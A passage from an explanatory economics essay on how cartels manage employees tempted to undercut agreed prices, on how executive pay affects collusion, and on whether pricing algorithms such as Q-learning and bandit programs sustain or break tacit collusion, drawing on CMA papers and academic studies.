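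ADM did not tell its sales staff about the cartel because, as one of its executives explained, a salesman could move to another company and report the price fixing. After repeated disputes over price cuts, members of the isostatic graphite cartel instead invited salesmen to their meetings to impress on them the importance of following their supervisors' pricing instructions. Employees who don't know about a cartel may undercut it. Telling them about it helps them understand why discounts are dangerous, but also enables them to report it to the authorities.

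As a compromise, many cartels told only some of their staff about the conspiracy. *High Prices and Low-Level Conspirators* (Leslie, 2022) describes two levels in the citric acid cartel. The "masters" were top executives who allocated market shares to within a tenth of a percentage point. The "sherpas", who included sales managers, exchanged price information and ran the cartel from day to day. The price of citric acid rose from 63 to 85 cents a pound. The copper plumbing tubes cartel also had two levels, which its members called "elephants" and "dung-movers".

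Leslie found that lower-level employees, the "sherpas", often did most of a cartel's work, including checking whether rivals were cheating. This complicates the CMA's picture of executives who collude and staff who compete. He also says that some American courts give little weight to price discussions between employees who have no pricing authority. Centralising pricing could therefore both stop a firm's sales staff from undercutting the cartel and make their conversations with rivals look less suspicious in court.

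Employees who can't cut prices can also compete in other ways. An officer at Christie's predicted that, with commissions fixed, department heads would try to win business by giving sellers inflated estimates of what their property would fetch. The officer proposed requiring three signatures for estimates above a certain amount.

Another precaution was to change the sales force's goal. The economists Robert Marshall and Leslie Marx argue that to stop members from secretly selling below the agreed price, a cartel has to change incentives inside each firm, because a sales force that chases volume will keep undercutting. Marshall's (2014) slides based on their book, *The Economics of Collusion*, list a change in sales incentives to "price before tonnage" as a "super plus factor", meaning conduct that strongly suggests explicit collusion. One example is the vitamins cartel, where the slogan "Price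 before Volume" appeared just before the alleged conspiracy began. In *Section 1 compliance*, Marshall and Marx (2013) warn companies that such a change is "highly problematic".

Telling salespeople to put price before volume is ambiguous evidence of collusion. The margin commission discussed earlier gives them the same incentive, and a firm with no contact with its rivals could adopt it simply to stop wasteful discounting. The evidence is much stronger when several rivals make the change at about the same time, or when a firm gives up market share that it could profitably have kept.

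### Raising prices without telling the sales staff

Executives could avoid most of these difficulties if their staff charged high prices without knowing about the collusion. In Harrington's cost-coordination model, described earlier, rival executives agree to overstate costs to their own staff. Suppose the true cost is $60, and sales staff normally add $20 in a strong market and $10 in a weak one. If executives tell them the cost is $75, the price rises from $80 to $95 in the strong market and from $70 to $85 in the weak one. The executives don't need to agree on a price for each market, and the staff still charge more where demand is stronger.

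According to Harrington, this scheme is more profitable than agreeing on one uniform price if the markets, or the firms' products, differ enough from each other. But compliance is hard to check. An executive could secretly step in and order lower prices, and Harrington notes that rivals would struggle to detect this because the scheme operates inside each firm.

The model assumes no conflict of interest within the firm, so it is not a theory of disloyal staff. Harrington only conjectures that the results would survive under pay schemes that create such a conflict. The assumption matters because a salesperson who earns a percentage of revenue has no reason to consider the cost figure, so inflating it would not change the price.

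Surcharges are one way around this problem. In a 2021 model by Chen, which Harrington summarises, executives set a surcharge, sales staff set a base price, and customers care only about the total. The firm can pay its staff more for base revenue than for surcharge revenue. The salesperson in the earlier example closes 50% of sales at $100 and 70% at $80. Suppose $60 of either price is a surcharge that earns no commission. A 10% commission on the rest then pays an average of $2.00 per customer at $100 and $1.40 at $80. The surcharge has the same effect as deducting a $60 cost before calculating a commission on margin. A higher surcharge would make the salesperson even less willing to discount.

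In Chen's model, each firm would choose a positive surcharge even without colluding. The surcharge leads the firm's own staff to charge more, which encourages the rival's staff to charge more too. If executives then coordinate their surcharges and leave the staff to compete on base prices, final prices and profits are the same as if the firms had colluded on the whole price. This result assumes the staff's pay scheme stays as it was under competition.

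Harrington (2017), in *Practices to be Explained and Policy Guidance to be Provided*, describes how more than 40 air cargo companies colluded on fuel surcharges from 2000 to 2006. British Airways' surcharge rose from 4 to 72 cents per kilogram. Rivals would have had trouble noticing if an airline secretly cut its base rate to win business, so it is puzzling that none did. Harrington suggests this may be because executives colluded while lower-level employees set the final price.

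The air cargo case does not fit this explanation neatly. Leslie reports that lower-level airline employees phoned and emailed their counterparts to confirm that every cartel member would raise its surcharge by the agreed amount. Some staff therefore knew about the agreement, even if those who quoted prices to customers did not.

### Executive pay and collusion

Executives are employees too, and may leave before competitors retaliate. But a firm can pay them in ways that make them behave more patiently.

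One way to keep managers from undercutting is to pay them in shares. In the earlier example of two rival firms, suppose the manager who sets the price owns 1% of the firm's shares and will sell them and retire at the end of this period. Undercutting raises this period's profit from $10 million to $18 million, but if investors foresee the price war, they immediately mark down the shares. Counting this period's dividend and the sale of the shares, the manager gets about $2 million by keeping the price high and $1.32 million by undercutting. The manager therefore keeps the price high, as a patient owner would, despite leaving the firm.

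Spagnolo (2000) proved a general version of this result in *Stock-Related Compensation and Product-Market Competition*. Share-based pay strengthens managers' incentives to support tacit collusion, and deferring that pay may make collusion sustainable at any discount factor. The result depends on a stock market with perfect foresight. If investors instead mistook the jump to $18 million for lasting success, they would bid up the shares, and the manager would profit from undercutting.

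A capped bonus can have a similar effect. If the manager's bonus stops growing once profit reaches $10 million, undercutting adds nothing to the bonus this period and reduces it by 40% in every later period. A manager who cares about the future at all will keep the price high. Spagnolo's *Managerial Incentives and Collusive Behaviour*, a working paper that became a 2005 journal article, shows that capped bonuses make collusion sustainable at any discount factor, as does the threat of losing a job that pays more than the manager could earn elsewhere. Managers who merely prefer steady profits can sustain collusion at lower discount factors than owners could.

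These results show which pay plans could support collusion, but they don't show that companies choose them for that purpose. Some cartels have rewarded collusion directly. According to Leslie's 2008 article on cartels and agency costs, employees in the folding-carton cartel sometimes received more than half their pay as bonuses, which depended largely on how well they fixed and stabilised prices. Leslie also points out that giving managers more shares, a standard remedy for agency problems, can strengthen their motive to fix prices, because a cartel may be profitable even after the authorities catch it. Members of the vitamins cartel kept an estimated $4–7 billion in excess profits after paying all their fines and damages.

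Statistical research on executives and cartels is more recent. Giebel and Rösner, in *Do Managerial Incentives Facilitate Collusion?*, examine how managers' pay affects whether cartels form and last, because contracts meant to align managers with shareholders may also make collusion more attractive. Giebel, Marvão and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Overconfidence and Collusion*, found that firms with overconfident chief executives were more likely to take part in cartels. They attribute this to such executives overestimating how well they can hide a cartel. The finding is an association, and it concerns beliefs about getting caught rather than pay, so it does not test Spagnolo's results.

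### When disloyalty helps the public

Leslie's 2008 article argues that an employee who betrays a cartel does the public a service, so the law should try to make the employees of colluding firms less loyal. Leslie proposes that courts imprison more of the individuals who fix prices, since an employer can find ways to reimburse a fine but not time in jail, and that employees who expose a cartel get immunity and a cash reward. Firms should also have reasons to turn their own employees in to prosecutors, so that employees stop trusting their employers. Even if nobody confesses, executives who fear betrayal will involve fewer people and guard information more closely, which makes a cartel harder to run. Such policies could damage useful trust within firms or encourage false accusations, but Leslie thinks neither risk is serious.

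These proposals and Leslie's main examples are about employees informing on a cartel, not undermining it by offering customers a discount. A former employee in the corrugated container industry gave investigators an interview in return for immunity. An employee of an electrical equipment maker announced that he would not lie to a grand jury. Christopher Davidge, Christie's chief executive, kept almost 500 pages of evidence as insurance and used it to negotiate a severance package.

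This distinction limits how far Leslie's argument supports the CMA's. Davidge was a senior conspirator with evidence to trade, whereas the CMA had in mind a salesperson trying to earn this month's commission. Rewards for informers would not encourage that salesperson, who may not know that there is a cartel to report. In the lysine case, the informer was Mark Whitacre, one of the two ADM executives who had told the other members to keep their sales staff under control.

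## Does automated pricing remove the temptation to undercut?

The CMA's 2018 paper suggests that automating prices could reduce agency slack because it leaves individual employees fewer pricing decisions to make. Software does not have an employee's personal reasons to undercut, such as earning a commission, seeking a promotion or planning to leave the firm soon.

If the firm in the earlier example replaced its impatient sales manager with an algorithm that used the firm's own discount factor of 0.95, the price would stay high.

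*Antitrust and the Robo-Seller* (Mehra, 2016) is about programs that take over sales work such as watching competitors and setting prices. Mehra expects these "robo-sellers" to be better than people at keeping prices above the competitive level without communicating. This would harm consumers and be hard to address under American antitrust law, which focuses on agreements between people.

Trod and GB eye, two sellers of posters on Amazon's UK site, agreed not to undercut each other and used repricing software to carry out the agreement. According to the CMA, they still had to keep in touch to check that the arrangement was working and to sort out problems with the software.

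The CMA's later website post, *AI and collusion* (2026), warns that rivals might share information through a common algorithm, and that AI agents might learn to coordinate without instructions to do so. It also says researchers have reached "no overall consensus". It does not mention agency slack. Because the post is mostly advice to businesses, the omission is hardly a retraction of the 2018 argument, but the post adds no evidence for it either.

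### The firm's own temptation

The main objection to the argument appears in the same 2018 paper, where the CMA thought it "not at all clear" that replacing a human price-setter with an algorithm would solve the problem that a colluding firm can itself gain in the short run by undercutting. The firm still has to choose which algorithm to run, and it can later replace a program that keeps prices high with one that undercuts.

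Employees and firms can therefore each have a reason to undercut, and automation directly addresses only the employee's. If the owners in the earlier example are short of cash and have a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.95, keeping the price high is worth $20 million to them and undercutting is worth $24 million. A program that maximizes their payoff will then undercut.

Software can also reduce the firm's temptation by speeding up retaliation. If a rival matches a price cut immediately, the cut brings in no extra profit, however impatient the firm is. Even the cash-strapped owners would keep the price high if their discount factor of 0.5 applied to a whole year and the rival reacted within a week. But faster retaliation also deters employees, as it did the earlier sales manager. If a firm's rivals automate, its own staff may stop undercutting even if the firm automates nothing.

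Fast retaliation deters undercutting only if rivals can see the price. The CMA notes that sellers of intermediate products, which other businesses buy as inputs, may not advertise their prices, so algorithms may do little to help rivals detect a cut. Many of the salespeople discussed so far negotiate privately with business customers, so agency slack may be common in the markets where fast retaliation is least useful.

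Some recent research treats the choice of algorithm as a game, and the results conflict. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) studies designers who choose the settings of Q-learning programs. In many experiments that produced high prices, the programs tried random prices less often over time. A designer could do better by switching to a different setting alone, so the high prices depended on a choice that was not in each firm's interest. When each designer chose the best reply to the other's settings, prices ended up only slightly above the competitive level.

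*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), however, found equilibria with collusive prices in experiments where firms chose a pretrained starting policy and a way of adapting it during competition. The policies came from Q-learning, a language model or a simpler learning method called UCB. When the firms had equal costs, each method had at least one such equilibrium. No firm gains by changing its choice alone in such an equilibrium, although firms might never reach it.

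Another paper, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), discusses the argument that firms would not stick with Q-learning if a rival could exploit their programs during training. Its own analysis starts after the firms have committed to learning algorithms, but the CMA was asking whether they would make that commitment.

### What commitment changes

A firm commits to a pricing policy when it gives up the ability to change it. Suppose a hotel programs its software in January to match the rate of a rival across the street, and can't reprogram it until March. If the rival knows this, it has little reason to cut its rate in February, because the software will match the cut. If the first hotel could rewrite the program at any time, the rival would have to guess whether the matching would continue.

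Salcedo (2016), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, modeled this idea with two firms that choose pricing algorithms and cannot change them for a while. Customers arrive at random, and from time to time a firm can decode its rival's algorithm and revise its own. If customers arrive often and chances to revise are rare, the firms' combined long-run profit is very close to the monopoly level in every equilibrium. Salcedo concluded that under these conditions algorithms "inevitably" lead to collusion.

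*Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2026) gives a simpler version that shows how this can happen. Two firms can each charge a high or a low price. Each earns 2 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns nothing.

Suppose firm B's program always charges the low price, and firm A has a chance to revise its own. A could also always charge the low price, or it could install a program that matches whatever B charges. Either choice earns A 1 for now. But if A installs the matching program, B decodes it when its own turn comes and sees that charging the high price would earn B 2, because A would follow. B then installs a matching program too, and both prices rise. Neither firm then gains by switching to the low price, because the other's program would immediately match the cut.

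Firms need almost no patience to keep the price high. Lamba and Zhuk prove that the high price is the only possible outcome when firms give very little weight to what happens after the next revision. Unlike in the standard theory of collusion, the rival's program reacts before a price cut can bring in any extra profit. A manager who cared only about this year's bonus could therefore choose the same matching program as a patient owner.

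Salcedo's assumptions are demanding. The CMA points out that his firms can observe every sale and work out how a rival's algorithm would respond to prices nobody has charged. Without that knowledge, B could not tell that A's program would follow a price increase. It may be impossible for a rival to decode a machine-learning system in this way when even the firm that owns the system can't explain the prices it sets. The CMA adds that if firms could read such offers in each other's programs, this might be called explicit communication.

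Lamba and Zhuk also calculated what Salcedo's limiting case implies about timing. At an interest rate of 5% a year, firms that gave equal weight to profits before and after the next revision would be revising their algorithms about once every 20 years. If they gave 90% of the weight to profits before the next revision, they would be revising once every 180 years. With a more realistic five revisions a year, nearly all the weight falls on profits after the next revision, and many outcomes become possible, including competitive ones.

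Lamba and Zhuk recover a weaker form of the result by assuming that firms respond only to the rival's current algorithm. Both firms then earn at least the competitive profit, and at least one eventually earns roughly the monopoly profit or more. Their algorithms react only to the rival's price, so they are simpler than Salcedo's and easy for a competitor to learn. The result is therefore more plausible for the "match the lowest price" programs that many online sellers use than for software that keeps learning.

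### A fast algorithm against a short-sighted rival

In Salcedo's model, both firms have an algorithm. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, study a market where only one firm has an algorithm and its rival cares only about current-period profit. That rival resembles the impatient employee of the previous section, and in standard theory it would make collusion impossible.

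The firm with the algorithm can have two advantages, speed and commitment. If it can change its price every 15 minutes and its rival only every hour, its response to the rival's new price can be in effect for 45 minutes before the rival can move again. The firm is also committed to how it responds, because it rarely reprograms the algorithm. The next table gives the results of Brown and MacKay's numerical example, in which production costs nothing and the two firms would maximise their joint profit by each charging 2.00 and earning 1.00.

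| Advantage of the firm with the algorithm | Its price | Rival's price | Its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Full commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 |
| Instant reaction only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 |

With both advantages, the firm programs its algorithm to charge 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15, and to undercut immediately if the rival charges anything else. The rival's best alternative is to charge 1.14, and the algorithm would then cut its price to 1.05. The rival earns about 0.76 either way, so it may as well charge 2.15. This holds even though the rival is short-sighted, because the algorithm punishes it within the current period.

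A firm that commits to a pricing algorithm is still as tempted to undercut its rival as it was before. With the rival's price at 2.15, the firm could cut its own price to about 1.38 and raise its profit from 1.21 to about 1.44. The price stays high only because the firm can't reprogram the algorithm in time to take advantage.

These values are extreme because they assume an infinitely patient firm, an instant reaction and no chance to reprogram. Less extreme values still have large effects. If commitment is complete, a speed advantage of more than about half the period lets the firm earn more than it would by colluding. The main model also assumes that the rival understands the threat. In an extension, the rival knows only its own prices and profits and adjusts by trial and error. It still ends up charging more than the competitive price, because each cut it tries attracts fewer customers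 than it would if the algorithm didn't respond, and customers can be worse off than under a cartel.

Firms differ in how quickly they can change prices. Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019) tracked allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers about 30% more. In a simulation that Brown and MacKay fitted to these data, differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, compared with a market in which all five retailers set prices simultaneously. The retailers in the model do not collude, and the model does not include employees' incentives.

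### Giving the price-setter a softer objective

Owners can also commit through the objective they give whoever sets the price, which economists call strategic delegation. John Vickers published an early model of it in 1985. Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) and Sklivas (1987) applied the idea to firms that compete on price. In these models, an owner who wants profit can sometimes earn more by telling the price-setter to maximise something else.

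Take the two hotels again. Suppose each one fills 100 rooms a night, minus 2 for every dollar of its own rate, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's rate. Each occupied room costs $34. A manager who counts the cost of a room as *k* dollars, and expects the rival to charge *r*, maximises profit by charging

(100 + 2*k* + *r*) ÷ 4

If both managers use the true cost of $34, both charge $56, fill 44 rooms and earn $968 a night.

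Now suppose one owner publicly tells the manager to price as if a room cost $37. That manager will charge more, and the rival, knowing this, will too, so the rates rise to $57.60 and $56.40. The first hotel's profit at the true cost rises to about $972. The rival earns even more, about $1,004, without changing its instructions.

If the second owner also announces a cost of $37, each hotel charges $58, fills 42 rooms and earns $1,008. Neither owner can then earn more by announcing a different figure. Guests pay $2 more than they would if both managers maximised true profit, even though the owners haven't agreed on anything. The rate is still below the $67 that would maximise the owners' joint profit.

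The inflated cost figure resembles the one in Harrington's cartel model, except that each owner picks it alone and makes it public. Owners can get the same effect with a pay plan. Fershtman and Judd found that under price competition, owners reward managers for less than the full profit from an extra sale. A revenue commission has the opposite effect, because the manager's pay doesn't depend on the cost of a room. But Sklivas found that delegation makes firms behave more competitively when they choose quantities instead of prices.

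An inflated cost figure is useful only if the rival can see it and trusts that it will last. Suppose both owners have announced $37, so the rival expects a rate of $58 and charges $58 itself. If the first owner secretly changes the figure back to $34, the manager charges $56.50 and fills 45 rooms, and profit rises from $1,008 to $1,012.50. The second owner has the same incentive, and each will expect the other to act on it, so both rates fall back to $56.

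An algorithm may be no more believable than a manager's contract as a promise not to undercut rivals. Rivals usually can't see the objective in a firm's software, and the firm may be able to change it in minutes. They can more easily learn from experience when and how a firm changes its prices, for example that a retailer does so only on Sundays, or that its software matches every cut within an hour. Brown and MacKay argue that investment in pricing technology makes a commitment to this kind of pattern credible.

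*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) applies the idea to an algorithm's learning speed, which firms choose in advance, partly to influence how the rival's prices will develop. Prices can then stay high for a long time, though they eventually reach the same competitive level as before. An owner could gain a lot in the meantime, especially if the market changes before prices finish falling.

### Who chooses the objective?

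In all these models, the owner chooses the algorithm. In a large company, the choice may fall to a pricing manager, who has a salary, a bonus and perhaps plans to leave.

Suppose the manager in the earlier example of two rival firms now configures pricing software instead of setting the price directly. The manager's bonus depends on profit in the calendar year, so the manager sets the software to maximise that year's profit. As before, the firm earns $10 million a period at the high price, $18 million when it undercuts, and $6 million after the rival retaliates. If each period is a quarter, keeping the price high all year earns $40 million. The firm can earn $48 million if the software keeps the price high for three quarters and undercuts in the fourth, because the retaliation won't begin until January.

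The owners lose $4 million a quarter from then on, so within six months they have lost the $8 million they gained, and the losses continue for as long as the retaliation does. The software cuts prices at year-end just as a salesperson with an annual target might. The agency problem has moved up a level, from the person who quotes the price to the person who configures the program. (Customers benefit from the low prices. The CMA considers an algorithm with a very short-term objective less likely to lead to tacit coordination.)

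The manager could also choose a poor proxy for profit. The CMA describes a repricing service for Amazon sellers that can adapt to goals such as meeting a sales target. It also describes an early learning rule called "win-continue, lose-reverse", which moves the price a little in one direction, checks whether revenue went up, and reverses direction if it didn't. For the earlier product that costs $60 to make, the rule would tend to lower the price from $100 towards $80, the price a salesperson on a revenue commission would choose.

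Owners may find this hard to spot. The CMA points out that even the employees who instruct a machine-learning system may not know whether profit rose because the firm attracted new customers, charged loyal ones more, or coordinated tacitly with rivals. But the system's objective is written down. The CMA suggests that a competition authority could audit it to see how much weight it gives to future profit, and an owner could do the same.

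There seems to be no direct evidence on whether managers with short-term bonuses choose algorithms that favor short-term results. The idea that they do is an inference from what is known about managers, including those in Benson's study who adjusted their staff's quotas to help meet their own. A good test would compare managers' pay plans with the objectives they give their software, before and after a change in pay, but firms rarely disclose those objectives.

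### What happened at German petrol stations

The best-known evidence on how prices change when many competing firms automate pricing comes from Germany, where pricing software that used artificial intelligence became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used official price records for about 16,000 German petrol stations from 2016 to 2018.

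No public record shows which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from sudden shifts in how many times a day a station changed its price, how large those changes were and how quickly it responded to rivals. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

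Stations that buy pricing software may also have better managers, so simply comparing them with other stations could mislead. The researchers therefore predicted a station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A brand's headquarters can subsidise software or train staff to use it, and its decision should not depend on conditions at any one station. They estimated the following changes in margins (the retail price before tax minus the wholesale price).

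| Station or market | Change in average margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| Adopter with no competitor in its postcode | No significant change |
| Adopter with competitors in its postcode | Up 0.9 cents per litre |
| Two-station market, one adopts | No change |
| Two-station market, both adopt | Up 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38% |

The estimates changed as the study developed. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise a later version that used four signs of adoption to classify about 20% of stations as adopters. In that version, margins rose by almost 40% in markets with two or three stations that all adopted. Ershov put that increase at 30% in a 2024 talk announced by MSI (2024). The main pattern remained in the published article, where Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) report that margins in these small markets rose only if every station adopted.

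Margins started rising about a year after both stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing. These stations also became more likely to cut prices immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Assad and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the algorithms gradually learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

The delay before margins rose counts against the explanation that software replaced employees who priced too low. Taking a decision away from an employee should affect prices fairly soon, and it is hard to see why it would take a year. Margins also didn't rise at stations with no competitors, where employees could still have set low prices out of carelessness or to save effort. That comparison can't rule out agency slack altogether, because employees at those stations had no rivals to undercut.

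The data can't settle the question, because they don't include employees' pay or who set prices before stations adopted the software. They also don't distinguish brand-owned stations from those owned by independent franchisees, and a franchisee who already set prices personally had no employee for the software to replace. The data don't include sales volumes either, so a higher margin per litre does not prove that a station's total profit rose.

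Even the identity of the software is uncertain. A trade magazine reported that a product from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available to German stations since the summer of 2017, but a2i told the researchers that it had never operated there. The software's objectives are also unclear. Station owners can give such software goals, such as maintaining market share, or set a minimum price. But one provider said that about 80–90% of owners keep the default operation, which suggests that in many cases neither the owner nor an employee chose what the algorithm would maximise.

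## Can a learning algorithm be as short-sighted as an employee?

A learning algorithm may never learn that undercutting starts a price war, or it may give the price war too little weight. Either way, it could cut prices much like an impatient salesperson would.

Q-learning is a good place to check this, because its patience is a number that the programmer types in. After every period, the program revises one of its estimates:

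Q(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) × Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′)]

- *s* is the situation the program was in, for example the prices both firms charged last period.
- *a* is the price it chose.
- Q(*s*, *a*) is its estimate of the long-run value, in today's money, of choosing *a* in situation *s*.
- π is the profit it has just earned.
- *s*′ is the situation that follows, and max Q(*s*′, *a*′) is the highest estimate for any price *a*′ available there.
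- δ is the discount factor.
- α is the learning rate, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how far one new result moves the old estimate.

Take the two rival firms from earlier, which earn $10 million a period at the high price, $18 million while undercutting and $6 million in a price war. One of them now uses Q-learning. Its rival charges the high price until the learner undercuts, then charges the competitive price forever. (During training, the programmer restarts the market at the high price from time to time, so that the learner can make the choice more than once.)

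Suppose α is 0.1 and δ is 0.95. At the high price, the learner's estimates so far are $150 million each for holding and undercutting. In a price war, its estimate for the best price is $120 million.

If the algorithm holds, it earns 10 and stays at the high price, where the best estimate is 150. The bracket is 10 + 0.95 × 150 = 152.5, so the new estimate for holding is 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 152.5 = 150.25.

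If it undercuts, it earns 18 and enters the price war. The bracketed term is 18 + 0.95 × 120 = 132, so the estimate for undercutting falls to 0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 132 = 148.2.

Holding now has the higher estimate. With enough repetitions, the estimates settle at 200 for holding and 132 for undercutting, the same values the patient firm calculated earlier. With a discount factor of 0, the bracket contains only the current profit, so the estimates settle at 10 and 18 and the learner undercuts. A learner with the sales manager's effective discount factor of 0.6175 would also undercut.

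But a discount factor of 0.95 makes no difference until the learner has been through some price wars. If its estimate of a price war's value had still been $150 million, undercutting would have scored 18 + 0.95 × 150, or 160.5, and would have looked like the better choice. Q-learning programs therefore experiment, usually by choosing a random price some of the time and the price with the highest estimate otherwise.

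### Two learners in the same market

A real rival may also be learning. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning programs in a simulated market and let them compete until their behaviour settled. Each program could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and could remember both firms' prices from the previous period. It therefore faced 225 possible situations and had to learn 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation. The discount factor was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time.

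Nobody instructed the programs to collude, and they could not communicate. They still earned between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made compared with competing firms, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. In the version that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the figure was 85%. It fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

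To find out why neither program undercut, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other then cut its price too, and prices returned to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money overall. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned on their own to punish undercutting.

In the same experiment, programs with lower discount factors, which made them less patient, earned lower profits. At a discount factor of 0.35, they earned only 16% of the extra profit. Even that overstates the coordination, since the spacing of the 15 prices could account for about 12% without any. On this evidence, short-sighted software behaves much as the theory of collusion predicts for short-sighted people.

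The punishment is now in dispute. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt the market, trained 1,024 pairs of programs and then switched off the learning to study the finished strategies. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, close to the original result. But they also calculated the most profitable plan against each program's partner, allowing for repeated deviations, and found that following it would have raised profit by 17.5% on average. Oddly, a program forced to raise its price got the same response as one forced to cut it.

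In about nine pairs out of ten, the two strategies led back to the same prices from any starting point. Calvano and colleagues saw something similar in 92% of their sessions and described it as the programs restarting cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think it undermines the case that the programs punish each other, because such a pair would return to its usual prices after any disturbance. In their view, prices stay high because neither program tries the strategies that would beat the other.

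In one test, they matched the trained programs with a scripted rival that charged a high price until someone undercut it and the competitive price forever after, like the rival in the worked example. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it and set off the permanent price war. Although they had trained with a patient discount factor of 0.95, these programs behaved like the impatient sales manager because they had never met this rival and, with learning switched off, couldn't find out how it would respond. When the researchers paired programs from different training runs, most of the coordination also disappeared, and the average price fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%.

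Another problem with the 2020 experiment is that, at middling settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle. If a period is an hour, that is 97 years, although prices began to rise much earlier. It is also unclear who would use such a program. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) note in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* that there is little evidence that Q-learning is widely used in commercial pricing.

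In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Kevin Frick tested a newer method, soft actor-critic, in the same kind of market. It uses one neural network to estimate how valuable each price is and another to choose prices. Learning about one price also changes the network's estimates for nearby prices, whereas Q-learning treats $1.80 and $1.81 as unrelated options. Soft actor-critic also experiments more where its estimates are less certain.

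Frick stopped each of 100 simulations after 50,000 periods, or just under six years of hourly prices. Each algorithm in each simulation was then tested once with a forced one-period price cut, which was unprofitable in 36% of tests. When the algorithms punished a cut, they did so for about one period and then gradually raised their prices again. When a cut was profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent.

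This is faster than Q-learning but much less reliable. On average, the algorithms earned about 30% of the extra profit from monopoly pricing, while prices chosen at random would have earned about 40%. The 36% figure is also hard to interpret, because the share of unprofitable cuts was already 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level. The pattern of prices after a forced cut in the successful cases is better evidence of learned punishment.

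### How a pricing program becomes short-sighted

A low discount factor is the obvious cause of short-sightedness in a learning algorithm, but a firm can produce the same effect without changing the discount factor.

One way to make a learning algorithm act as short-sightedly as an employee is to reward it with a proxy for profit, such as revenue. This should affect the algorithm as it affected the manager paid on revenue. With a discount factor of 0.85, the algorithm should learn to hold the price if its reward is profit and to undercut if its reward is revenue, even though it is equally patient in both cases.

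Conversion, the share of visitors who buy, would be an even worse proxy. In the earlier example of a product that costs $60 to make, 50% of customers buy at $100 and 70% at $80. A program rewarded for conversion will choose $80 over $100 and then keep lowering the price, even below cost, until it reaches whatever minimum the firm has set.

Short tests are another cause of short-sightedness. Online sellers can try a new price for a couple of weeks and keep it if profit goes up. Suppose the firm in the example tests whether undercutting earns more than the high price, and its rival takes one period to react.

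| Length of test | Total profit from holding ($ million) | Total profit from undercutting ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 10 | 18 |
| 2 periods | 20 | 24 |
| 3 periods | 30 | 30 |
| 4 periods | 40 | 36 |

Any test shorter than three periods favours the price cut, because the data end before most of the damage happens. An owner who intends to maximise long-run profit could still make this mistake, which is the same as paying a manager on this year's results.

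In each of these cases, the program cuts the price because it is optimizing an objective that somebody specified badly. Unlike a salesperson who cuts prices to earn a bonus, it gains nothing from doing so.

This difference affects which remedies work. The threat of dismissal was enough to stop the impatient sales manager from undercutting, but it would not affect a program unless the programmer subtracted a penalty from its reward. The firm can, however, raise a program's discount factor directly, without the higher pay or longer career it might have to offer a manager.

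A program can also be short-sighted because its model of demand leaves out rivals. The software estimates how many units it would sell at each of its own prices, as a monopolist would, and picks the most profitable price. It therefore can't anticipate retaliation. Even so, it can keep prices high instead of constantly undercutting rivals.

### High prices without foresight

Each of the two hotels in the earlier example fills 100 rooms, minus 2 for every dollar of its own rate, plus 1 for every dollar of its rival's. A filled room costs the hotel $34. Suppose that both hotels use software that ignores the other hotel, and that the two programs happen to experiment at the same times and in the same direction. When both hotels raise their rates by a dollar, each fills two fewer rooms because of its own increase and one more because of its rival's. Each program therefore estimates that a one-dollar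 increase empties one room, when a hotel that raised its rate alone would lose two.

Guests now look half as sensitive to price as they are. The programs calculate that the best rate is $67, which is the monopoly price. If the hotels had experimented independently, each program would have found the correct sensitivity of two rooms per dollar, and their rates would have drifted down to the competitive $56. In both cases, the programs maximize only tonight's profit.

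In 2015, the operations researchers William Cooper, Tito Homem-de-Mello and Anton Kleywegt analysed two sellers who leave each other out of their demand models. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) reports their finding that such sellers can settle at any price in a continuous range. Calvano and colleagues use the phrase "collusion by mistake" when discussing the same work.

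The mistake doesn't depend on a demand model. Suppose the two rival firms can each charge only a high price or a low one, with the same profits as before. Two identical learning algorithms with a discount factor of 0 both try the high price in the first period and the low price in the second. Each records $10 million for the high price and $6 million for the low one, so both go back to the high price and stay there. Neither algorithm has a record of the $18 million that would tempt a short-sighted salesperson, because neither has charged the low price while the other charged the high one.

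Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, studied this two-price game with bandit algorithms, which keep track of the average payoff from each option and don't know that a rival exists. Whether prices ended up high depended on how much randomness the algorithms used:

- Identical algorithms with no randomness always ended at the high price, as in the example, because they made the same choices at the same times.
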